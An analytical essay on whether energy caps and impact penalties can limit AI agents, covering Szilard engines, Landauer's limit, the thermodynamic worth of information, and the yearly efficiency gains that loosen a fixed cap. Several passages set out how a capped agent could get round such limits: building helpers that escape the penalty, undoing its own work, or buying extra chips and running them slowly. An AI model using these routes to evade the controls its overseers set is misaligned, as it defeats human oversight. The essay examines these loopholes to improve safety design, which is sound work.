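The measure also avoids one side of Saturn's dilemma. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that every act has a tiny effect on everything in its future light cone. An AI that counted each affected thing would find all its actions equally bad, and would behave as if it had no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an undecided voter, who then swings an election because he ate apricots instead of biscuits.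 The consequence is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so the AI's choice barely changes the odds. The Arbital article describes a danger here too, since an AI might release a poison because it can't foresee who will be hurt.

This approach gives up external measurement. The AI calculates R from its own predictions, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that bad programming could let it change how it makes them. The facts used to calculate R can't include the AI's own electricity use, because that would immediately reveal whether the AI was on, so the penalty has to leave out the quantity that an outsider can measure most easily.

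Setting μ is also dangerous. The AI's designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it step by step. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and become dangerous on the next. In many cases no safe value may exist, because news that the AI had done anything at all could change the future of AI or economic policy. Several low-impact AIs might also have a large combined impact.

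Comparing the present with a world without the AI causes its own problems, which *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews. An agent that compares the present with the state in which it started has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If the comparison is with a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows this offsetting behaviour in an agent whose task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt. Arbital imagines an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths the same.

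An agent can avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from then on. But if it is driving a car into a bend, doing nothing means a crash. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that doing nothing is not always safe. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy has suggested judging an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. In the car example, the comparison would be with a human driver.

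A cap on energy released has the same difficulty, because deciding whether to count the school's heating against an agent's cap requires asking what would have happened otherwise. A plug meter avoids this question only because it doesn't measure anything the agent does beyond the plug.

Some later penalties measure changes in what the agent itself could achieve and compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that once such an agent has built a helper, it can do nothing from then on and incur no penalty, whatever the helper does. Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, says that penalising the building of helpers would require a general way to identify one, a problem he suspects nobody can solve. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts is less vulnerable to this problem,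 because a change to the world counts whoever makes it. But Arbital describes two AIs, each of which would take over the task if the other stopped, so each concludes that it makes no difference even though their combined effect is very large.

### A boundary that an auditor could apply

An accounting boundary is useful for safety only if different auditors with the same records arrive at about the same figure and higher figures go with greater harm. Auditors can agree on a plug meter's reading, but a higher reading does not mean greater harm. The impact penalty is meant to track harm, but it is measured against the world in which the AI stayed off, which no auditor can observe.

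Physical quantities measure harm poorly, even when they cover the whole planet. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that over a billion years the planets will move far from their present orbits. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. A count of joules would also rank killing everyone as the smaller effect.

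A more practical route is to count harmful kinds of action directly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes giving an agent and all its helpers a shared budget with separate ceilings, including ones on the number of irreversible effects, the total "blast radius" of its actions (how far the damage could spread) and the cost of computing. The surrounding software keeps the count, the agent can't negotiate the limits, and no ceiling can rise as work passes from helper to helper. This would catch the forged transfers if the software treated a payment as irreversible. But somebody has to rate every kind of action beforehand, and an agent can look for a harmful action with a low rating. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) still lists how to express an agent's budget among its open problems.

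Researchers could test the proposed boundaries on records of what real agents have done, including harmful cases. Several auditors would independently apply the same written rule to the same records, and a separate group would judge how much harm each action did. If the auditors' totals for one agent ranged from 5 to 1,005 kWh, as they could for the agent with the helper, they would disagree about whether it had exceeded a 100 kWh limit. If the totals agreed but the thief still had one of the lowest, auditors could apply the rule consistently, but it would not prevent the harm. An energy-based rule would have to produce consistent totals and limit harmful actions in cases its designers had not seen, and do better than a simple count of irreversible actions.

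## What a bit of information is worth in joules

An auditor monitoring the boundary around an agent has to consider information as well as energy, because a password can cross in a message too small to show on a meter. If information had a fixed value in joules, the auditor could count each message toward the agent's energy cap. Physics does provide such a value, based on a thought experiment that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1929.

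### An engine that runs on one bit

Szilard imagined a box containing a single gas molecule, with walls at a constant temperature T. Sagawa and Ueda (2012), in *Information Thermodynamics*, describe how the engine runs:

1. The molecule bounces around the whole box, which has volume V.
2. Someone slides a thin barrier into the middle. The molecule is now in the left half or the right half, with equal probability.
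3. The operator looks to see which half it is in. The answer is one bit of information.
4. The operator lets the barrier slide slowly away from the molecule to the far wall, like a piston. The molecule pushes the barrier along, which can lift a tiny weight, and it draws heat from the walls to replace the energy it gives up.

At the end the molecule has the whole box to itself again, and the engine is ready for another round. The work follows from the gas law. One molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, so expanding from V/2 to V yields

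work = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln(V ÷ V/2) = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Lifting an apple by a metre would take 3.5 × 10²⁰ such rounds.

The engine turns heat from surroundings at a single temperature entirely into work, but it doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics. The operator has to know which way to let the barrier slide, and has to store that knowledge somewhere. Szilard argued that the measurement must produce entropy. Physicists now also count the work needed to erase the record before the operator can reuse the memory. By Landauer's principle, erasing it takes at least as much work as the engine delivered, so the full cycle can't produce net work.

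### A bound for any engine

Sagawa and Ueda extended Szilard's result to any system in contact with surroundings at one temperature. If an operator measures the system and then acts on the result, the average work they can extract is at most

W ≤ −ΔF + kT × I.

Here −ΔF is the drop in the system's free energy, which is the limit on extracted work without measurement. I is the mutual information, the amount by which the measurement reduces uncertainty about the system. It is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and one bit is ln 2 (about 0.69) nats. Szilard's engine starts and ends with the same free energy, so ΔF is zero and the bound is kT ln 2.

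A faulty sensor shows why the formula uses mutual information. Suppose the operator's sensor names the wrong half of the box one time in ten. The mutual information is then

ln 2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.37 nats,

which is about half a bit, so the engine can yield at most 0.37 kT per round. To reach that, the operator should stop the barrier when the molecule's supposed side fills 90% of the box. Pushing it all the way to the wall would sometimes mean squeezing the molecule into no space at all, which would take unlimited work.

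For an engine that runs between a hot body and a cold one, the information term adds to the ordinary limit on work from heat. In a room at 300 K, a kilowatt-hour of heat at 373 K can yield at most 0.2 kWh of work. Getting another 0.01 kWh would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ bits of information about the engine's molecules, or more than a trillion terabytes. Erasing those bits afterwards would use up at least the 0.01 kWh gained, so information of this kind is no threat to an energy cap.

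### Two experiments

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) turned information into usable energy. They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface so that the pair could only rotate. Electric fields made the pair's energy rise in steps as it turned in one direction, like a spiral staircase. Random jostling by the surrounding water occasionally knocked the pair up a step, but left alone it would move down more often than up.

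A camera recorded the angle of the beads every 44 milliseconds. If they had reached a chosen region, a computer shifted the landscape so that they would tend to settle one step higher. The beads climbed when the computer reacted within 1.1 milliseconds and slid down when it reacted too slowly.

The beads were in the chosen region in 5.9% of the measurements, so each measurement provided 0.22 nats on average. Per cycle, the beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the fields supplied as work, which is 28% of the maximum the information allowed. Part of the shortfall came from shifting the landscape suddenly, and part from not using the other 94% of the measurements. At 0.062 kT per cycle, the beads would need about five trillion years to gain one joule.

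The camera and the computer used far more energy than the beads gained, so the second law held for the whole apparatus. But an auditor who counted only the beads and the water would see free energy appear without enough work coming in to explain it, because the computer's electricity would be outside the accounting boundary.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, measured the opposite conversion, the heat released by erasing a bit. Their memory was a glass bead about two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser switching rapidly between two points gave the bead two resting places separated by an energy barrier. The left place stood for 0 and the right for 1.

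To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. The procedure was the same wherever the bead began. They repeated it a few hundred times for each setting and calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path. Slower erasure released less heat. Their fitted curve gives about 1.5 kT when the drag lasts 10 seconds and 0.9 kT when it lasts 40. When they estimated the limit for very slow erasure from the data, they got 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical 0.69 kT.

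The agreement is good, though the individual measurements had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. In at least one run in twenty, the bead had escaped to the wrong side by the time the barrier was back up, and the researchers averaged the heat only over runs in which the drag had moved it to the correct side. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the first test of the principle as a test of partial erasure and presents a more precise method. According to *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020), the average heat levelled off at Landauer's limit in both kinds of experiment.

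### Disagreement about the exact price

Physicists have proposed several versions of the information bound, which give different numbers for the same engine. Barato and Seifert (2013), in *Unifying Three Perspectives on Information Processing in Stochastic Thermodynamics*, derived three limits on the work available from one simple device. They note that Sagawa and Ueda's version leaves out the energy needed to make the measurement and erase the result.

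Horowitz and Sandberg (2014), in *Second-law-like inequalities with information and their interpretations*, explain part of the difference. They found that two of the information measures each equal the least usable energy needed to acquire the information with a particular kind of measuring device. One of these measures becomes infinite when the device tracks a particle's velocity without error, so the bound is still true but no longer limits anything.

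In *When trajectory-based bounds fail*, Ruiz-Pino, Bellon and Prados (2026) compared three bounds in an experiment. Their engine was a tiny flexible strip that vibrated about 1,100 times a second, with random movements of about a nanometre. At regular intervals they measured which side of the centre it was on, then extracted work by using an electric force to shift its resting point to that side. They then deliberately added noise to the measurements. When the measurements were nearly perfect, a bound that used the whole history of readings was the closest. Over a wide range of noise, a simpler bound that ignored the earlier readings was closer. They conclude that the thermodynamic value of information depends on the context.

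These disputes matter for engine design but hardly matter for a cap on an AI. All the bounds in the 2026 experiment remained valid, and they differed by amounts comparable to kT. An auditor could use any of them and still count a gigabyte as worth less than a billionth of a joule.

### What the price leaves out

Szilard's engine uses information about a single molecule, so each bit gives access to one molecule's worth of work. Suppose instead that one half of the box contains a mole of gas, which is 6 × 10²³ molecules, and the other half is empty. An agent has to release one of two latches. The correct latch lets the gas push the barrier towards the empty end and deliver about 1,700 joules, and the wrong one lets the gas escape without doing work.

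An agent that guesses gets 850 joules on average, and one that knows which half contains the gas gets all 1,700, so one bit adds 850 joules, or 3 × 10²³ times kT ln 2. Sagawa and Ueda's bound still holds, because the compressed gas already contained the free energy and the bit only let the agent extract it reliably.

*Work extraction with feedback control using limited resources* (Hartle, Wolpert and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of situation in general, for an agent that can choose only from a fixed set of ways to extract work. Compared with a random choice, the benefit of an informed one often exceeds the thermodynamic value of the information "by many orders of magnitude". A bad choice can even lose work. If the operator of Szilard's engine treats the sensor that is right 90% of the time as though it were right 99.99% of the time, the engine uses up 0.23 kT per round instead of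 yielding 0.37 kT.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a different kind of limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. It concerns how much a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system's final state:

reduction with looking ≤ best reduction without looking + information gathered.

Suppose a hospital has eight circuit breakers, each on or off at random, and a robot has to turn them all off. The robot can only flip breakers. If it can't see them, flipping them leaves all eight bits of uncertainty. If it sees three, it can make sure those three are off, leaving five bits. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* states that each bit a controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty. A robot with a master switch could remove all eight bits without looking.

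This limits what an uninformed agent can do, but like empowerment, it doesn't depend on what the outcomes are. For example, the robot needs eight bits whether the breakers control the reading lamps or the operating theatres.

### Information that matters to its holder

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call a system's information about its surroundings meaningful if the system needs it to keep existing. They test this by scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings, then comparing how well the system maintains itself with and without them.

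Moving rocks between fields doesn't change how fast they crumble, so a rock's connection with its field has almost no value to it. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter depends on remembering where, so moving it to a different forest makes it more likely to die. The value of information can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it.

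They measure how well a system maintains itself by its entropy, because a living thing can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged. They then look for the smallest part of the information that would keep the system going equally well. In one example, an animal has one bit of information about which of two places contains its food and 1,000 bits of useless information about its surroundings, so only one of the 1,001 bits is meaningful.

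They also compare the benefit of information with its thermodynamic cost. Acquiring information often takes some work, but it "may carry an arbitrarily large benefit", such as by revealing a large source of free energy or a danger. They call the benefit per bit, measured as the entropy the system avoids, the thermodynamic multiplier. Suppose a bird has hidden seeds containing 50,000 joules in one of 1,024 equally likely places. Remembering the place takes ten bits, which are worth a total of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at kT ln 2 each.

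This theory comes much closer to measuring how information is used than a figure in joules per bit does, but an auditor could not simply adopt it. Researchers have to choose how to measure survival and over what period, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that low entropy alone doesn't distinguish a human from a rhinoceros. Survival is also the wrong test for harm. If an agent used a stolen password to shut down a hospital and then deleted itself, the password would not have helped the agent survive and so would not count as meaningful under this definition.

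### The key and the search

The energy value of information can be very different from its usefulness. Suppose a random 256-bit key protects a file or a bank account. At kT ln 2 per bit, the key is worth about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is the work 256 Szilard engines could deliver if each bit recorded which half of one engine's box contained the molecule.

An agent without the key would need 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules to try every possibility at Landauer's limit, which is more than any energy cap would allow. Even an average search, which finds the key halfway through, would use energy equivalent to the mass of nearly a billion Suns.

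The picture changes quickly if the agent knows part of the key.

| Bits of the key already known | Keys left to try | Least energy to try them all, in joules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 176 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3,500 |
| 200 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0002 |
| 256 | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |

In a brute-force search for a 256-bit string, each bit learned halves the remaining search. Learning the first bit saves 1.7 × 10⁵⁶ joules and learning the last saves 2.9 × 10⁻²¹, though thermodynamics sets the same minimum energy for both. An agent capped at one gigawatt-hour and computing at Landauer's limit could try every combination of about 110 unknown bits, so it would need to know the other 146 already. Real computers use far more energy per attempt, so an agent running on one would need to know more.

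These figures assume that each attempt erases a bit, which a reversible computer could avoid. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge without erasing any information released much less than kT ln 2. The figures also assume a truly random key. If the owner generated the key from a single word in a list of a million, an agent that knew the list and the method would need to find only about 20 bits.

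Copying the key takes almost no energy. The only minimum is the energy needed to blank the memory that receives the copy, another 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Even a device that used a billion times as much would make a copy with less than a billionth of a joule, and copies for a million agents would take less than a thousandth of a joule in total.

Using the key also takes little energy, because an agent that has it can open the file or the account in the same few steps as the owner. If the account contains $100,000, the agent could buy a gigawatt-hour of electricity with the money. The key's value depends on facts unrelated to its physical form. If the owner changes the lock, the old key will be useless, though it will still contain 256 bits and be worth the same 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

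An energy cap can limit a blind search, but not the use or copying of what an agent already knows. A capped agent's power therefore depends heavily on what it knew at the start and what it can learn from others. Its designers could limit incoming information directly, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, about as long as a short street address. It would be hard to filter out something that small while still letting the agent read ordinary email.

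### Knowledge that makes energy usable

What an agent knows can also change how much usable energy it has. Until the end of 1938, nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split. People used uranium to colour glass and pottery, and burning a kilogram of it in air would have released about 5 million joules, much less than burning a kilogram of coal.

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann then found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and splitting all of it in a kilogram of the metal releases about 6 × 10¹¹ joules. That is more than 100,000 times as much as burning the whole kilogram, though the discovery had not changed the metal. The explanation fits on a few pages, and if those contain 100,000 bits, their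 thermodynamic equivalent is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

In Hartle and colleagues' terms, the discovery of fission added a new method rather than only helping people choose among the ones they had. But the discovery was not enough on its own. The first reactor, which started up four years later, needed uranium and hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite. An agent that knows how to release a great deal of energy may still lack the materials, which is another reason to cap matter along with energy.

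The uranium's free energy was there all along if the account includes every process that the laws of physics allow, but a cap that counted energy this way would be useless in practice. A quarter-litre glass of ordinary water contains enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to release more than 100 kWh if someone fused all of it. An agent limited to holding 100 kWh would therefore exceed its cap by holding one glass of water.

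An auditor could instead count only the energy that known processes can release. The cap would then be conversion-proof only for the conversions on the auditor's list. In 1937, the list for uranium included chemical reactions but not fission, so an auditor would have counted a kilogram of uranium as 5 million joules, or about 1.4 kWh. An agent that had worked out fission for itself and had a reactor could have produced thousands of times more heat than the auditor had counted.

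The number of joules to cap therefore depends on what the agent knows, as well as on its surroundings and the materials it controls. Auditors would have to revise their list of processes after every relevant discovery, and a capable agent might make the discovery before they did. Meters would not register the change until the agent began releasing the energy.

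## How much computing a joule buys, and how fast that changes

A discovery like fission could loosen an energy cap overnight, but ordinary progress in chips and software loosens it all the time. For an agent whose work is mostly thinking, the relation is

useful output = joules × operations per joule × output per operation,

where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. As in White's law of culture, a cap on energy leaves efficiency free. Here efficiency has two parts, and gains in them multiply.

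### Operations per joule

The Nvidia H100 can perform up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). With 100 kWh, the amount novalis wanted to allow an Oracle, an agent could perform at most 5 × 10²⁰ such operations on H100s.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, bases its 40% a year on leading chips, whose efficiency doubles about every two years. In a separate analysis of a wider range of machine-learning chips, it found a doubling every three years, or 26% a year. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Google's Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the company's latest AI chip as 30 times as efficient as the first one it offered to the public, in 2018, which comes to about 60%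 a year. That would match the pace of computers in general from 1946 to 2009. A growth factor of 1.4 a year is a reasonable middle figure.

### Output per operation

Software can get the same answer with fewer operations or with operations that use less energy, and Elsworth and colleagues list several ways Google does this. Some models consist of many parts and use only a few for any one prompt, which cuts calculations and data transfer 10- to 100-fold. Others store their numbers with fewer digits. A small model can draft the next few words for a large one to check, so that the large model skips steps wherever the draft is right. Engineers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model then answers most prompts.

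Teaching a small model takes energy too, and like the training energy of any downloaded model, it never crosses the capped agent's own meter.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares three estimates of how fast software improves. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold a year from the prices of open models (which anyone may download and run), after removing the effect of falling hardware prices.

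The three estimates agree more closely than expected, since Epoch AI's concerns training and Gundlach's comes from prices. A capped agent usually runs a model that is already trained, so the energy needed to run it matters most for the cap. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a much higher figure for this, reporting that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year from software and hardware together. If chips account for a factor of 1.4, software accounts for a factor of about seven.

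At the low end, *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a Stanford University study, measures models small enough to run on a personal computer. It divides a model's accuracy on real-world questions by the power the computer draws. That ratio improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year, through better models and chips. The measure is awkward for setting a cap because power is energy per second. A model that takes twice as long at the same power and accuracy uses twice the joules but gets the same score.

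### Google's measurement of a prompt

The most careful public measurement of a working system is Google's. Elsworth and colleagues metered the machines behind the Gemini assistant in May 2025 and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 864 joules. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods added 0.02, and cooling and power conversion added another 0.02. When the team counted only the AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of data centres, it got 0.10 Wh, so the choice of what to count alone changed the result 2.4-fold.

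They also reported that the energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and attributed a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. This implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. An outside estimate for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023 was 3 Wh, so some of the fall may reflect an inefficient starting point.

To find the median, the team calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models from low to high, and counts prompts along the ranking until it reaches the halfway point. The reported median is the average for the model at that point. If 60% of prompts go to a large model that uses 8 Wh per prompt and the rest go to a small one that uses 0.24 Wh, the median is 8 Wh. If the large model's share drops to 45% the next year, the median falls 33-fold to 0.24 Wh, although neither model has changed and the average prompt uses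 only 24% less energy. Google's fall may have happened differently, but the published figures don't rule out that a shift between models explains much of it.

Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, argues that Google's median hides the few very demanding prompts that may use much of the energy, and points out that the company's total energy use keeps rising. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, is friendlier, crediting Google for metering real machines, including idle ones, but he wanted figures for the heaviest prompts and for each token. He also lists what the number leaves out, including training, images, video, and the AI answers in Google's search engine. Windows Central noted that Google's paper had not been peer reviewed.

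An estimate of 0.24 Wh for an ordinary text prompt is believable. Epoch AI independently estimated 0.3 Wh for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh without explaining the method. The 33-fold fall in energy per prompt is a much weaker guide to how much thinking a joule provides, because a prompt isn't a fixed amount of output. Nobody checked whether the 2025 answers were at least as good as those from 2024.

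### What 100 kWh buys

100 kWh is enough for about 417,000 prompts at 0.24 Wh each. Other uses of AI give very different totals. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The remaining figures come from Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which takes them from Epoch AI and the IEA. The two figures for agents count only the energy used by the AI chips.

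| Request | Energy each | Number for 100 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 417,000 |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | 167,000 |
| Standard request to an AI agent | 1.1 Wh | 91,000 |
| Prompt with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh | 40,000 |
| Prompt with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh | 2,500 |
| Request to an agent that reasons at length | 50 Wh | 2,000 |

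For concerns about agents, the relevant figure is in the last row, and it is 200 times smaller than the one in the first. The IEA notes that agents, video and long reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

The number in the first row is lower than the chips' rated efficiency would suggest. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot response takes about 100 trillion operations, so the 5 × 10²⁰ operations an H100 could theoretically perform on 100 kWh should cover five million responses. The real total is a twelfth of that. Memory, cooling and idle machines use some of the energy, and chips rarely run at full speed because they have to wait for data. A regulator who used a data sheet to convert joules into operations would overestimate what today's agents can do, and engineers could still close the gap.

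The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 100 kWh would power one for 5,000 hours, or 208 days. A cap of 100 kWh a day would power 208 brains continuously. This shows that some physical system can work out whatever a skilled person can in seven months within a 100 kWh cap, although the comparison leaves out the rest of the body and decades of learning. Today's agents may be close to the brain's energy efficiency on some tasks. A 50 Wh request uses as much energy as a brain does in two and a half hours, so an agent that completes more than two and a half hours of human work per request already gets more done per joule than a brain does.

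### How fast a fixed cap loosens

To hold output constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap each year by the combined improvement in chips and software. If chips improve 1.4-fold and software threefold, the divisor is 4.2. If software instead improves sixfold, which is still below the IEA's implied figure, the divisor is 8.4. The table also includes the slower 2.3-fold rate from *Intelligence per Watt*.

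| Years from now | Cap at 2.3-fold a year | Cap at 4.2-fold a year | Cap at 8.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 kWh | 100 kWh | 100 kWh |
| 1 | 43 kWh | 24 kWh | 12 kWh |
| 2 | 19 kWh | 5.7 kWh | 1.4 kWh |
| 3 | 8.2 kWh | 1.3 kWh | 170 Wh |
| 5 | 1.5 kWh | 77 Wh | 2.4 Wh |

If efficiency improves at the fastest assumed rate, the agent's energy allowance would fall within five years to what ten median Gemini prompts used in 2025. A regulator who left the cap at 100 kWh would by then be allowing computing that takes more than four gigawatt-hours today.

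Multiplying the two rates probably overstates the total a little, because some improvements are counted in both. For example, chips do more operations per joule on shorter numbers, and the switch to shorter numbers is also counted as a software improvement. But the total also leaves out some progress, because these rates only measure how much less energy AI needs for things it can already do. They don't cover tasks that no system could do last year with any amount of energy, which are often the tasks a safety cap is meant to limit.

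### How far efficiency can still rise

Defenders of an energy cap can answer that these gains must end. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the limit for chips of the present type from the energy they must lose in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. Their central estimate for the best possible chip was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Chip makers would reach that limit in 16 years if efficiency grew by 40% a year, and in 23 years if it grew by 26%.

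Even that chip would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, nearly 20,000 times Landauer's limit for erasing four bits at 300 K. A different kind of hardware could in principle be more efficient.

How far a whole AI system is from the limit depends on what one counts. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* describes a calculation by Alec Litowitz, Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov. They treat a token as 12 bits, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and estimate that today's chips use 50 quintillion (5 × 10¹⁹) times more, or about 1.7 joules. But the 12 bits cover only the token, not the computation needed to choose it. If a response needs 100 trillion operations and each erases 16 bits, the minimum is about 5 millionths of a joule, some 200 million times below Google's 864 joules. The rest of the 50 quintillion, a factor of roughly 300 billion, could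 come only from software that found the right words with almost no calculation.

The gains must eventually stop, but the end date doesn't help someone setting a cap now. Closing the whole gap that Litowitz and his co-authors calculated would take 32 years if the gains continued at 4.2-fold a year. Nobody knows where software improvement will stall, because most kinds of thinking have no proven minimum number of operations.

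### Slower machines and reversible computing

The reversible computing that Bennett described could in principle go below Landauer's limit, but only by running more slowly. In a typical reversible device, the heat per step is proportional to the step's speed.

An agent could make up for slow steps by using more machines. Say the heat per step is a/τ, where τ is the time each step takes and a is a constant. If M machines share N steps over a total time t, each step can take τ = Mt/N, so the total energy is

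E = N × a/τ = aN²/(Mt).

Solving for N gives the number of steps that a fixed energy cap allows:

N = √(E × M × t / a).

With a hundred times as many machines, or a hundred times as long to run, the agent gets ten times as many steps from the same joules. On such hardware, a cap in joules limits thinking only if something else limits machines and time. This is another reason to cap matter along with energy, and a reason to set a deadline too.

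The energy advantage of reversible computing is theoretical for now. A machine that uses a little power just by being switched on loses this advantage if it runs slowly for long enough, and all present chips leak current. No AI company is known to run its models on reversible hardware.

### Watts per intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to derive a minimum that would hold for any hardware and any software. He defines intelligence I as a weighted sum of scores on a set of tasks, each between 0 and 1. He then assumes that a system can't score more than a fixed amount α for each irreversible bit operation it performs, so that N operations give at most I = αN. Each operation costs at least kT ln 2, and real hardware multiplies that by an overhead factor F. For a system that runs for a time τ, the power needed per unit of intelligence is then at least

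F × kT ln 2 / (α × τ).

A cap in joules limits total energy, so the minimum doesn't depend on how long the computation takes. The minimum energy to reach a score I is F × kT ln 2 × I/α, where F is the hardware's overhead factor, kT ln 2 is the minimum energy per irreversible operation, and α is the most points each operation can add. If each point on a test takes at least a trillion irreversible operations, 100 points take at least 10¹⁴. That many operations require at least 3 × 10⁻⁷ joules on perfect hardware and 3 joules on hardware with an overhead factor of ten million.

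With perfect hardware, F is 1 and the only way left to improve is to raise α, as Perrier himself concludes. The bound stops being useful for a cap at that point, because the theory gives no upper limit for α, which is the "output per operation" factor under another name. α is a constant in the theory, but programmers raise it every year.

The assumption that intelligence needs irreversible operations is also open to doubt. Perrier argues that planning overwrites memory because it involves comparing possible futures and discarding most of them. Bennett's method would let a machine keep the decision and run the comparisons backwards to restore its blank memory. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the assumption holds.

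### Energy or hardware as the binding limit

Hardware costs more than energy, which is one objection to the view that energy will restrain AI without any cap. An H100 costs around $30,000, while the 1 kW of power it needs costs under $900 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $3,500 over four years. Ostrovsky concludes that operators who can pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power, and gives the example of xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines.

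Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov also think that the shortage today is in chips and data centres. They calculate that the electricity likely to be available to AI in the United States in 2028 could produce 225,000 tokens a day for each person on Earth, while use in mid-2024 was about 125. This comparison overstates the surplus because it sets 2024's demand against 2028's supply, and agents use far more tokens than people chatting do.

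The IEA reports that developers are queuing for grid connections and gas turbines, and it expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last at least until the end of 2027. Electricity is cheap, but a new supply is slow to get. The delay affects a company building a gigawatt site but hardly affects a single agent, for which 100 kWh costs about $10.

Because hardware makes up most of the cost of computing, operators now run expensive chips as hard as they can, which wastes energy. An agent under an energy cap would do the opposite, a consequence that neither side of this dispute discusses. It could buy the newest chips, buy more of them than it needed, and run each one slowly at a low voltage, which takes less energy per operation even on ordinary hardware. This would let it spend money to get more operations without using more energy, which is the kind of exchange a conversion-proof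 cap should prevent. The 2023 estimate puts the eventual advantage from better chips of the present type at about 200-fold, which gives a rough size for this loophole.

### Keeping the cap up to date

Advocates also reply that the most capable systems keep using more energy even as they become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train leading models has doubled every year, and the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Cheaper computing has raised demand faster than it has saved energy. The price of a million tokens fell from $60 to 6 cents between late 2021 and late 2024, but AI's total electricity use rose.

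A capped agent would therefore fall behind. If efficiency improves 4.2-fold a year for everyone and the leading developers also double their energy use each year, the agent's output halves every year relative to theirs. After five years it would be a thirty-second of its original share, even though the agent's own output had risen 1,300-fold. How reassuring this is depends on the harm. Breaking into a bank that defends itself with the latest AI may get harder for the agent, but working out how to make a known poison doesn't get harder as other systems improve.

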